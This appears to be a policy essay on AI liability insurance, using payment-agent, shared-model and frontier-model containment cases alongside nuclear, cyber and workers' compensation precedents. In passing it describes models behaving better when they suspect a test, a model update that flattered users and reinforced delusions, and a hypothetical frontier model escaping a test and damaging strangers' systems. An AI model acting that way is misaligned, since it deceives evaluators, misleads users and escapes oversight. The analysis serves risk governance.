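Other differences are harder to fix. Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Trout and colleagues note that a model that refuses a harmful request at first may give in by the tenth attempt, so a test that makes each request only once can miss the problem. Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that a measured rate of false answers changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business that uses it. The wholesaler's best test would probably be to run last year's invoices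 through the agent and compare the results with what its staff paid. This would include unusual invoices in the right proportion, but not new kinds of fraud that appear later.

### How nuclear insurers priced rare accidents

Insurers have priced rare accidents with little data before, and we can estimate from their premiums how likely they thought an accident was. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the average liability premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, for $500 million of cover. If the insurers had no expenses and every accident used up the full limit, that premium would pay for one accident about every 455 years.

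In 1981, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues studied nuclear insurance premiums in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. Trout reports that the premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A 1975 government study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the first rate would mean a serious accident about every four years, and the second about every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' rate was more accurate.

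This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that insurers understood reactors better than the government's engineers. A premium includes a margin for uncertainty, which raises the accident rate it implies. The United States has also run roughly 100 reactors since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 without another core meltdown, so one in 400 would have been far too high for later decades, although plants became safer after the accident. The insurers may have done well mainly because they allowed for dangers that the engineers' calculations left out, and AI insurers would be wise to do the same.

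Trout finds that insurers generally price a risk well if they know it exists, and badly if they haven't thought of it. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. In the payments case, an insurer that tested only for wrong payments would charge nothing for the chance that the agent leaks suppliers' bank details.

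Nuclear insurers also charge safer plants less. Their engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with safety assessments by the regulator and the industry's institute, so they seem to reflect real differences in safety between plants. Trout and colleagues put the difference in premiums at up to about 40%, and say cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. *Preparing for the Improbable*, by Dubin and Rothwell, finds in a theoretical model that payments based on each reactor's risk would produce more safety than equal payments.

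A 40% discount would save the wholesaler about $185,000 a year, which could pay for someone to check large transfers. For the discount to be fair, the insurer needs a consistent way to score safeguards. Fire insurers use a schedule that gives each US community up to 105.5 points for its fire service, water supply and emergency communications. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for AI agents. They would give more credit for a design that stops text in an incoming document from controlling the agent than for a filter that tries to spot malicious text, because a clever attacker may get past the filter.

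### When one failure hits many customers

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. Its losses average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3.1 million, and a once-in-200-years loss is about $19 million. If the losses all share one cause, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

To meet the usual regulatory standard of surviving a once-in-200-years loss, this insurer would need about $9 million of capital beyond its expected claims if the losses were independent, and $990 million if they had a common cause. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, it costs $900 per policy in the first case and $99,000 in the second, compared with an expected loss of $10,000 per policy.

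A rarer shared failure might not affect the required capital at all. Suppose 0.9 percentage points of each customer's 1% risk came from its own accidents and 0.1 from a shared failure. The once-in-200-years loss would be about $18 million. The insurer could meet the regulator's standard and still go bankrupt in the one year in 1,000 when the shared failure happened and it owed $1 billion.

Trout and colleagues' figure of over 80% of deployments for three providers comes from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In the next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic has 55% of companies' spending on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share rose from 88% to 95% in a year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Spending also overstates the three companies' share of use, which can be at most 81%, because open-source models account for 19% of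 use but only 4% of spending.

The largest provider's share matters more to an insurer than the total for all three. Suppose the 1,000 customers were divided among providers in the same proportions as spending, and each provider had an independent 1% chance of a failure that cost each of its customers $1 million. The once-in-200-years loss would be at least $550 million. With the previous year's shares, when Anthropic had 40%, the loss would have been about $400 million.

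These examples assume that a failure hits every customer of a provider, which is probably too pessimistic. Each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Data from the payments company Ramp is consistent with this. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reports that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, while only 56.8% pay for AI at all, so at least half of those that pay for AI pay both companies. But a business that pays both may not be able to switch a particular agent between them, and a backup helps much more when a model stops working than when it gives wrong answers without any obvious sign of failure. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model in a way that made it flatter users and reinforce their delusions,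 and took about a week to reverse the change.

Insuring deployers that use different AI models wouldn't protect an insurer from every common cause of claims. A court ruling that made deployers liable for more kinds of harm would increase claims from all of them at once.

Trout and colleagues think correlated losses are manageable for now, largely because insurers exclude them or set low limits. In the wholesaler's premium, the 25% loading adds $60,000, which covers a 10% return on $600,000 of capital. If the policy had a $3 million limit, that capital would be enough only if one failure could use up no more than about a fifth of the total limits the insurer had sold. A lower limit for shared failures could keep the loss within that range, but without one, a 25% loading is probably far too little.

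### Measuring use and changing the price

The wholesaler's premium also assumes that the agent will make 200,000 payments, but insurers often don't know how much their customers use AI. Proeve describes many insurers that simply add an AI clause to a technology company's professional liability policy and base the price on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims.

Headcount is an especially poor guide. Kharazian reports that Ramp's median customer spends $16.32 per employee on AI each month, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200, about 625 times as much. If two companies with the same number of staff paid the same premium, the light user could be paying for much of the heavy user's risk. Spending on AI would be a better measure, but it can fall while use rises. Kharazian reports that the average price of the text that models process fell by 21% in one month. Counting payments makes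 more sense for the wholesaler, whose premium comes to about $2.31 per payment at 200,000 payments a year.

Use can also grow quickly after a policy starts. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' annual spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in one year. If the wholesaler's payments grew fivefold soon after it bought a fixed-price policy, the insurer would expect $1.2 million in claims but have only $462,000 in premiums.

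Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data from model providers and cloud companies, much as some car insurers use devices that record how people drive. The data could show

- which version of a model the customer uses,
- whether the provider's content filters are on,
- how often the agent moves money or changes other systems, and
- whether people really approve the actions they are supposed to approve.

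An insurer could then respond if the wholesaler switched off a filter or gave its agent new powers, instead of finding out at renewal or after an accident.

This kind of monitoring would expose sensitive information. Records of an agent's payments reveal a company's suppliers, prices and sales, and may include personal data about people who never agreed to share it. Proeve says policyholders also fear that insurers will use their data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's system and does nothing about it could be sued. Many of these problems would be smaller if the insurer received only summary figures, such as the number of payments and the share that a person approved, and could see the full records only after a claim.

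An insurer that could raise the price during the policy after every bad test result would hand much of the risk back to its customers and give them a reason to stop testing or to hide near misses. A reasonable compromise would let the premium rise automatically with the number of payments but allow other increases only when the customer makes a major change, such as giving the agent a new power. The insurer would then bear the risk of bad news about an unchanged system until the policy ended.

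Getting the data from model providers could also harm competition. An insurer with exclusive access to one provider's records could price that provider's customers better than any rival. The provider would have an interest in keeping records in a way that shifted blame from its model to the customer's settings. Companies that run open-source models on their own machines would have no provider to supply the data, and might pay higher premiums even if their systems were just as safe. If discounts went mainly to customers of the largest providers, more companies would use those providers, and a single failure would cost insurers more. Insurers could avoid these problems by accepting records that customers keep themselves, as long as the records follow a common format and someone independent checks them.

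## Checking whether insurance makes AI safer

An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Insurance therefore makes AI safer only if insured companies cause less harm than they would without it.

### What to compare

Suppose an uninsured company's AI agents do an average of $1 million of harm to other people each year. The company buys liability insurance and starts checking the agents' work less carefully, and the harm rises to $1.3 million. The insurer then sends in engineers, whose advice cuts it to $1.1 million. The insurer can truthfully say that its engineers prevent $200,000 of harm a year, but the agents still do $100,000 more harm a year than they did before the company was insured.

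Nobody can observe the same company both with and without insurance in the same year, so researchers have to compare different companies or different years. Suppose 200 careful companies and 100 careless ones apply for cover, and each careful company has a 10% chance of an accident in a year, while each careless one has a 50% chance. If the insurer accepts only the careful companies, the accident rate will be 80% lower among insured companies than among uninsured ones, even though insurance has prevented no accidents.

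Differences in how carefully insured and uninsured customers behave can also reflect who chooses to buy insurance. Trout cites research from Germany and the United States which found that people who bought more insurance against natural disasters also took more precautions, apparently because they were more worried or more cautious to begin with.

Comparing different years avoids this problem but creates others. Accidents may become rarer because the technology has improved. An insurer may also pay fewer claims because its lawyers have got better at fighting them, even if its customers do as much harm as before.

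### Why sceptics expect little

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Many people hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, and offer discounts to customers that adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it did little to improve security.

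Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, had already questioned what they call the "regulation thesis", the idea that insurers reduce harm much as a regulator would. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says such sceptics see insurers' safety efforts as a Band-Aid for a problem that insurance itself created. In the example above, the engineers' advice offset only part of the carelessness that followed the purchase of the policy.

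To encourage safety, an insurer has to know which customers are careful. Cyber insurers have relied mainly on questionnaires, and a company could say it used multi-factor authentication without realising it had left some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. Suppose a $50,000 filter would prevent $80,000 of harm a year. An uninsured company that had to pay for the harm would buy the filter, but a fully insured company whose premium depended only on its revenue would save nothing by buying it.

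Cyber insurers also had poor data on past attacks. Companies didn't have to report most of them, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

An insurer that knows how to check its customers may still decide not to. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect customers and brokers to favour insurers that ask few questions, as they have in cyber insurance. Rivals can also benefit from an insurer's safety work. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 improving a customer's system, which cuts expected claims by $40,000 a year. The insurer gains $70,000 if the customer stays for three years, but loses $10,000 if a rival wins the customer after one year by offering a lower price.

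The most worrying possibility is that an insurer finds it cheaper to reduce legal liability than to reduce harm. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for a developer's accidents. It could cut this by $2 million by spending either $1 million on better containment or $500,000 on lawyers who keep evidence of carelessness out of court. The lawyers would save the insurer more, but they would prevent no accidents and leave victims with less compensation.

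Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI accidents and to audit and test their systems, instead of waiting for insurers to do so. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and could become frequent enough for insurers to predict. They also concede that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems as insurers. This concession matters because the failures of cyber insurance don't show that a regulator would have done better.

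### Why insurers might do better

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimists' case before the current AI industry existed, arguing in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of their article, explains why insurers would want to. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any claim it prevents. It can also attract customers by finding cheap precautions and passing on some of the savings. Customers know what precautions they have taken but often don't know how much these help, and an insurer with thousands of claims can tell them.

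Insurers can also encourage precautions that protect other people. LoJack, a hidden transmitter, helps police find stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but an individual owner has no reason to pay for that benefit. An insurer that covers many of those cars does have a reason. The Cato Institute article reports that insurers often cut premiums by 20% for owners who install LoJack.

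Trout accepts that insurance wouldn't make a company safer if the company were well informed and had to pay for all the harm it did, because it would already take every precaution worth its cost. Insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care, which Trout thinks is true of frontier developers. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining.

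Developers are competing for customers, who will reward a model that gives fewer false answers but may not notice when a developer prevents a rare catastrophe. An insurer doesn't care which developer wins, so it can demand the same precautions from all of them. Trout points out that accurate premiums wouldn't be enough, because each developer would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. The insurer would have to set conditions or pay for safety research itself.

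Developers, like insurers, have reason to leave safety research to others, but an insurer that covered all the developers would have a reason to fund it. A single serious accident could also turn the public against every developer, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, and each developer would like the others to pay for preventing one.

Insurance could also lead an overconfident developer to take more precautions. Suppose a developer thinks it has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and its insurer thinks the chance is one in 500. A $1 million precaution would halve the risk. The developer expects it to save only $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't take the precaution on its own. But the insurer could offer to cut the premium by $2 million in return, which would make the precaution worth buying. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer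 has taken the precaution, and it reduces harm at a sensible cost only if the insurer's estimate is more accurate than the developer's.

Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay full damages, wasn't the main problem at the largest companies. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions in 2025. Many start-ups couldn't, although Anthropic probably now has enough cash to do so.

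Trout argues that other motives matter more, guessing that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is plausible, but people who would ignore $20 billion in reserves might ignore an insurance premium too. An insurer would then need the power to stop a project by refusing to cover it, which it has only if the law makes insurance compulsory.

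Trout expects insurance to help most when the victims are people who aren't the company's customers. Customers can leave a company whose product keeps harming them, which already gives it a reason to fix the product, but other victims don't have that influence. Trout also sets out the conditions under which insurers would make good use of their position.

| | Insurance is more likely to reduce harm if | It is less likely to if |
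|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | There are a few large companies with good records | There are many small customers, each too costly to inspect |
| Risk | Liability is clear and one accident could cost the insurer a great deal | Harm appears decades later, criminals adapt to precautions, or lawyers can easily defeat claims |
| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it together | It belongs to the company it insures |
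| Market | One insurer covers most of the industry, so it keeps the benefit of its safety work | Insurers compete by cutting prices and relaxing conditions |

Under negligence law, a single insurer that covered the whole industry could also save money by keeping safety standards low, because courts often judge a company's care partly by what others in its industry do. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability. Strict liability would also give developers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, although they might still hide evidence that their model caused the accident.

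The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Trout, even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. Both sides want governments to make companies disclose more. Weil and Arnold (2025), who are sympathetic to AI insurance, told a California working group that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI insurance market could meet Trout's conditions, which few markets meet without government help.

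### Evidence on cars, fuel tanks and oil wells

Some US car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. In a study that Trout cites, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to accept the offer, and that taking part made drivers 30% safer.

But all of these drivers were insured, so the study can't show whether insured drivers do less harm than uninsured ones. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied this using changes in US state laws and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. Both findings can be true, because monitoring can make insured drivers much safer even if insurance makes drivers less careful overall.

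Underground fuel tanks are more like the hazards that industrial insurers deal with. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White followed individual sites for 14 years, during which Michigan switched from a state fund that paid for cleaning up leaks to private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%. Unlike the state fund, private insurers charge more for tanks that are more likely to leak, which gives owners a reason to replace them. This is good evidence that insurance prevents more accidents when its price depends on risk, but it doesn't show that either kind of insurance is better than none.

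Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers get financial guarantees for environmental damage from their wells. Some small producers, many with poor environmental records, left the business, and pollution fell. Choosing safer customers prevented harm here because producers that couldn't get a guarantee had to stop drilling. If the guarantees had been voluntary, these producers could have kept drilling without them.

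Trout finds a similar pattern in other research on pollution. Insurance seems to reduce rare, severe accidents such as oil spills, but it does little to prevent small, frequent releases and sometimes makes companies less careful about them. This supports Trout's focus on catastrophes, although an oil company's insurer can inspect a tank or pipeline much more easily than an AI insurer can inspect a model's goals.

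### Workers' compensation

Before the 1910s, injured American workers usually had to prove their employer was careless to be compensated. States then began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and generally required them to insure. According to Trout, insurers' inspectors and safety engineers worked to reduce injuries, and better technology and safety practices halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

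This is weak evidence about insurance, because it compares different years without a control group. Most states had passed their laws well before 1926. In the following two decades, factories replaced dangerous machines, unions grew, and the Depression and the Second World War changed who worked and what they made. The laws also changed both who was liable and who had insurance. Even if the laws caused the whole fall, employers might have become just as careful under strict liability without insurance.

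The results also differed between industries. The economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in US coal mines rose after states introduced workers' compensation. Miners often worked out of their supervisors' sight, so employers had trouble enforcing precautions even when they had a financial reason to.

The evidence is better on how insurers price this cover. Many use experience rating, which raises an employer's premium if its workers make more claims than expected. The Cato Institute article reports direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. The larger effect there is plausible, because a large firm has enough injuries for its record to indicate how safe it is. But an employer can also lower its premium by contesting claims or discouraging workers from making them, so fewer claims don't prove that fewer workers were injured.

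Experience rating might work for a company whose AI agents make many small mistakes. It would be useless for a developer that had never had a catastrophe, since its claims record would look the same whether it was careful or lucky.

### Cyber insurance

Both sides cite cyber insurance. Trout points out that the industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, is under control even though insurers still set individual customers' prices crudely. That loss ratio shows that insurers charge enough in total, but not that they prevent attacks. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and its customers suffer the same attacks the next year, the ratio falls to 35%.

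One insurer may have a lower loss ratio than another because it prevented attacks, picked safer customers or charged more. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to follow the same customers over several years and count attacks as well as payments.

Trout argues that even crude prices help, because a premium that rises with a company's size discourages it from doing too much of a risky activity. This could be useful when a company has many AI agents, but the premium wouldn't make each agent safer, and a few million dollars wouldn't slow a developer that spends billions on computing power.

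Cyber insurers have improved since the ransomware surge. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. They also agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably sped up its adoption, because companies that wanted cover had to install it. But software companies and regulators were promoting it at the same time, so many companies would have adopted it anyway.

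The strongest evidence that insurers sometimes hinder safety comes from investigations after cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found, in more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others, that lawyers often limit what investigators write down or share for fear that someone will use it in a lawsuit. Insurers often supply these lawyers, and Trout acknowledges that the lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

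We can't tell from interviews how many later attacks this caused, but a company that never learns how hackers got in is more likely to leave the same weakness open, and insurers lose the data they need to work out which precautions work. A lawyer with the same priorities might well have advised OpenAI not to let METR publish its report on the July breach.

Trout's remedy is to make companies disclose more and to clarify liability. Laws that require companies to report data breaches have made incidents harder to hide, and Trout thinks they led insurers to do more to prevent harm. If so, insurers improved partly because of regulation, which is consistent with both the sceptics' view and Trout's.

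### Directors' liability insurance

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the directors' and officers' insurance industry for a study published in 2006. Trout cites their finding that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully reduce misconduct, even though they lose money when managers behave badly.

Part of the difficulty is that insurers don't know what to ask for. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability insurance, objects that "corporate governance" is too broad and vague for insurers to promote. It can include who sits on the board, how much directors earn and how well they oversee the company. "AI safety" is at least as broad, so an insurer would need a list of specific precautions and evidence that each one works.

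Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims did try to change their customers' behaviour, but mostly by coaching them on how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat workers better. Neither this study nor Baker and Griffith's measures how much misconduct there would have been without insurance, but they do show that an insurer with a lot to lose won't necessarily work on prevention.

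### What this implies for the three cases

In the payments case, where a wholesaler's AI agent sends $2 million to the wrong people, the wholesaler already has a strong reason to be careful because it would lose its own money. If it bought a policy with a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would bear almost 99% of that loss, and the wholesaler might stop checking large transfers. The insurer could more than make up for this by requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000, which it could verify from the payment records. So whether insurance makes the wholesaler safer depends largely on whether the insurer sets and enforces such a condition.

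Insurance is less likely to make smaller deployers safer. An insurer that charges $5,000 a year can't afford to send an engineer, and will probably rely on a questionnaire. It could still help by telling its customers about a cheap precaution they hadn't heard of.

In the shared-model case, where a defect in one model costs 5,000 deployers $1 billion in total, the developer can best prevent the accident, but the deployers' insurers have no contract with it. Suppose each deployer's policy pays up to $50,000 for such a failure, and the chance of one is 5% a year. An insurer covering 500 of the deployers would expect to lose $1.25 million a year, and all the deployers' insurers together would expect to lose $12.5 million. If the developer could prevent the failure with $5 million of extra testing, the insurers would gain by paying for it together, but no single insurer would gain by paying for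 it alone. Insurers that exclude failures in someone else's model would have no reason to contribute.

The developer has its own reason to prevent the defect, since many of the 5,000 deployers would switch to a rival if it occurred. This makes insurance less necessary here than in the containment case, in which a frontier model escapes from a test and does $100 billion of damage to strangers' systems. Those strangers aren't customers who could switch to a rival, and the developer may be overconfident or in a hurry. An insurer could also study each frontier developer closely, because there are so few.

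Insurance has the most room to help in the containment case, but today's market isn't set up for it. Developers' current policies would pay only a tiny fraction of the damage. Because liability depends mainly on proof of carelessness, developers have a reason to hide evidence. No specialised insurer has a large sum at stake across the industry, and a developer can choose to insure itself. A compulsory policy worth billions from an independent, specialised insurer would give that insurer a much stronger reason to inspect the developer's test environments.

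Even that insurer might not know which precautions would keep a model contained, and its losses would stop at the policy limit. It would therefore be unwise to drop compulsory audits or incident reports because a developer had insurance. These audits and reports would also give the insurer much of the information it needs.

### How to test the claim for AI

To find out whether insurance makes AI safer, researchers need to compare similar companies with and without it, using a measure of harm that doesn't come from insurance claims. Insured companies report their losses to get compensated, while uninsured ones may not report theirs, so insurance could appear to cause accidents when it only caused more of them to be reported. An insurer could also show that customers with good test scores have fewer claims, which would help it set prices but wouldn't show that insurance had made anyone safer.

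A government or foundation could run a randomised trial to test whether insurance makes deployers safer. It would find companies that use AI agents but have no AI insurance, and offer a random half of them a large discount on a policy. Independent evaluators would then give every company's agents the same tests, and payment records would show how much money was misdirected. If insurance reduced the share of companies with a serious accident from 10% to 8% a year, the trial would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many companies refused the discount. A second trial, in which the insurer inspected only a random half of its customers, could show how much of any benefit came from inspections.

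Researchers could run a cheaper test by studying companies whose insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal", because they are removing cover instead of setting standards. Companies renew their policies in different months, so some lose their AI cover earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. If companies start to supervise their AI more closely after losing cover, their old policies were probably making them careless. Researchers would have to confirm that each company had noticed the exclusion, since many don't read their policies until they have a claim.

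Neither approach would work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them and catastrophes are too rare. Researchers would have to track warning signs instead, such as how often models escape test environments, how long staff take to stop the test, and whether the same weakness appears again. If a law made insurance compulsory, evaluators should start collecting these figures at least a year before it took effect. They would also need legal access to the developers' records, because a developer or insurer that feared a lawsuit would have a reason to stop recording the warning signs.

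## Covering losses too large for one insurer

A specialised insurer with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to inspect a frontier developer, but it would also need enough money to pay claims of that size. Today's dedicated AI policies pay at most about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. Such limits would easily cover the payments case, in which a wholesaler's AI agent sends $2 million to the wrong people. They might also cover the shared-model case, in which a defect in one model costs 5,000 deployers $1 billion in total. They would cover only a small part of the containment case, in which a frontier model escapes from a test and does $100 billion of damage.

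### Where private cover ends

Suppose a developer wants a $20 billion policy, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected loss is only $20 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $20 billion in the year of the accident. If it holds that much capital and investors want a 10% return on it, the capital costs $2 billion a year, a hundred times the expected loss.

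Insurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks. A reinsurer that covers Florida hurricanes, Japanese earthquakes and AI accidents doesn't expect large losses from all three in the same year. If $20 billion could back ten such risks, the annual cost of holding that capital for each would fall to a tenth, or $200 million.

Reinsurance works less well for AI, because one catastrophe could hurt the reinsurer in several ways at once. It might face claims under policies that never mention AI, and its investments might lose value. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, so even an insurer with no AI customers would probably lose money.

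Nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe either. If one expert puts the annual chance of a claim at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 100, the expected loss on the $20 billion policy is $2 million a year by the first estimate and $200 million by the second. An insurer may find no buyers if it charges for the higher figure, and may go bankrupt if it charges for the lower one.

### Building cover in layers

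A developer can get more cover by combining several sources of money, each of which pays only the part of a loss that exceeds the layers below it:

1. The developer pays the first part itself, which gives it a reason to prevent small accidents.
2. Its insurers and their reinsurers pay the next part.
3. The rest of the industry pays after that, either from a shared fund or through retrospective assessments, which every member of a pool owes after an accident at any one of them.
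4. Investors who have agreed to bear some of the risk in return for high interest lose their money.
5. The state pays some or all of what remains.

The state should pay last, because developers and insurers would have less reason to prevent accidents if taxpayers paid first. CSIS recommends the same order, with federal money covering only losses that exceed the industry's coverage.

### How the US nuclear system works

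The best-developed example is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't sell nuclear operators enough liability cover. The Act channels the cost of claims to the plant's operator, and claims are paid in stages. The figures below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

First, each US nuclear plant site carries $500 million of liability insurance. Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies, sells it. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know how much nuclear risk they hold.

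If damage from a nuclear accident exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess. They owe the same amount for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025), up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. After a $2 billion accident, they would owe about $15.8 million per reactor, so a company with 20 reactors would pay about $316 million even if the accident happened at someone else's plant.

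If a court finds that this may not be enough, the owners can owe up to 5% more, about $7.9 million per reactor or $750 million in all. The three sums total just over $16 billion.

The industry's liability stops at $16 billion. Congress has committed to considering whether victims need more help beyond that, but it hasn't promised any particular amount. Any further compensation would depend on a political decision, even though people often describe the government as the third layer.

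The $15 billion is also promised rather than set aside in advance, and the owners can pay in instalments. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, the limits for each plant in 2004 were $10 million a year and $95.8 million in total, so paying the full amount would have taken almost ten years. The auditors examined plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies may not have to pay their debts. An AI developer could likewise put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets, so an AI scheme should make the parent company guarantee payment.

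Under the US system, the other owners have never had to contribute. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million they then had available. In Japan, compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion, roughly four times what the US system could raise. The Japanese government advanced most of the money, and the country's other nuclear operators are helping to repay it.

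The US government's role used to be larger. In 1957 private insurers provided $60 million and the government promised another $500 million. As more reactors opened, the owners' assessments gradually replaced the government's promise, which ended for large reactors in 1982. Trout and colleagues report that the system has earned the government a modest net revenue. An AI scheme could start with a similar federal promise and reduce it as the industry grew.

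### The cap and the charge of subsidy

People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability, then $560 million. The US Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), finding that Congress had a legitimate reason to encourage nuclear power. It also thought the act gave victims a fair substitute for their ordinary right to sue, because it assured them a fund, made it easier to claim, and committed Congress to act if the money ran out. A similar cap for AI would be easier to defend if victims received something comparable in return.

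Critics object that the cap is a subsidy. Without it, nuclear operators would owe more after the worst accidents, so they would have to hold more insurance or accept a greater risk of bankruptcy. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth up to $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40, even though the US nuclear industry was already decades old when both were made.

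A liability cap matters less to a company that a large accident would bankrupt anyway, because it could never have paid the damages above the cap. But some frontier developers are worth far more than a nuclear utility, so capping their liability would save them money they could have paid to victims.

### How the nuclear industry polices itself

Price-Anderson pays for harm to the public. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site so that the owner can stabilise and clean up the plant after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this cover. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so one operator's accident costs the others money.

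After Three Mile Island, the operators also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and rate each plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, who don't want their plants to rank last.

INPO has sometimes gone further, as it did with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the company's management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left. The case suggests that pressure from other companies works much better when a regulator can close the plant.

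Trout credits insurers with much of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants. Insurers probably helped, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), stricter federal rules and better equipment arrived in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to insurance.

### A worked example for AI

According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with roughly $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose six frontier developers each carry $500 million of insurance and, after an accident at any one of them, all six split any losses above that amount equally, up to $5 billion each.

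| Damage | Insurance pays | Each developer pays | Left for the state or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $500 million | About $1.9 billion | Nothing |
| $30.5 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | $69.5 billion |

The pool would give developers a reason to watch each other. If each of the six had a one-in-1,000 chance every year of causing a $12 billion accident, together they would owe an average of $69 million a year in assessments. Joint inspections that halved the risk would save them an average of $34.5 million a year, enough to pay for a serious inspection programme.

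But equal shares also give each developer less reason to be careful. The one that caused the $12 billion accident would pay $1.9 billion, the same as each of its innocent rivals. It would be better to make that developer pay first. If it paid $5 billion before the others paid anything, each of the other five would owe $1.3 billion.

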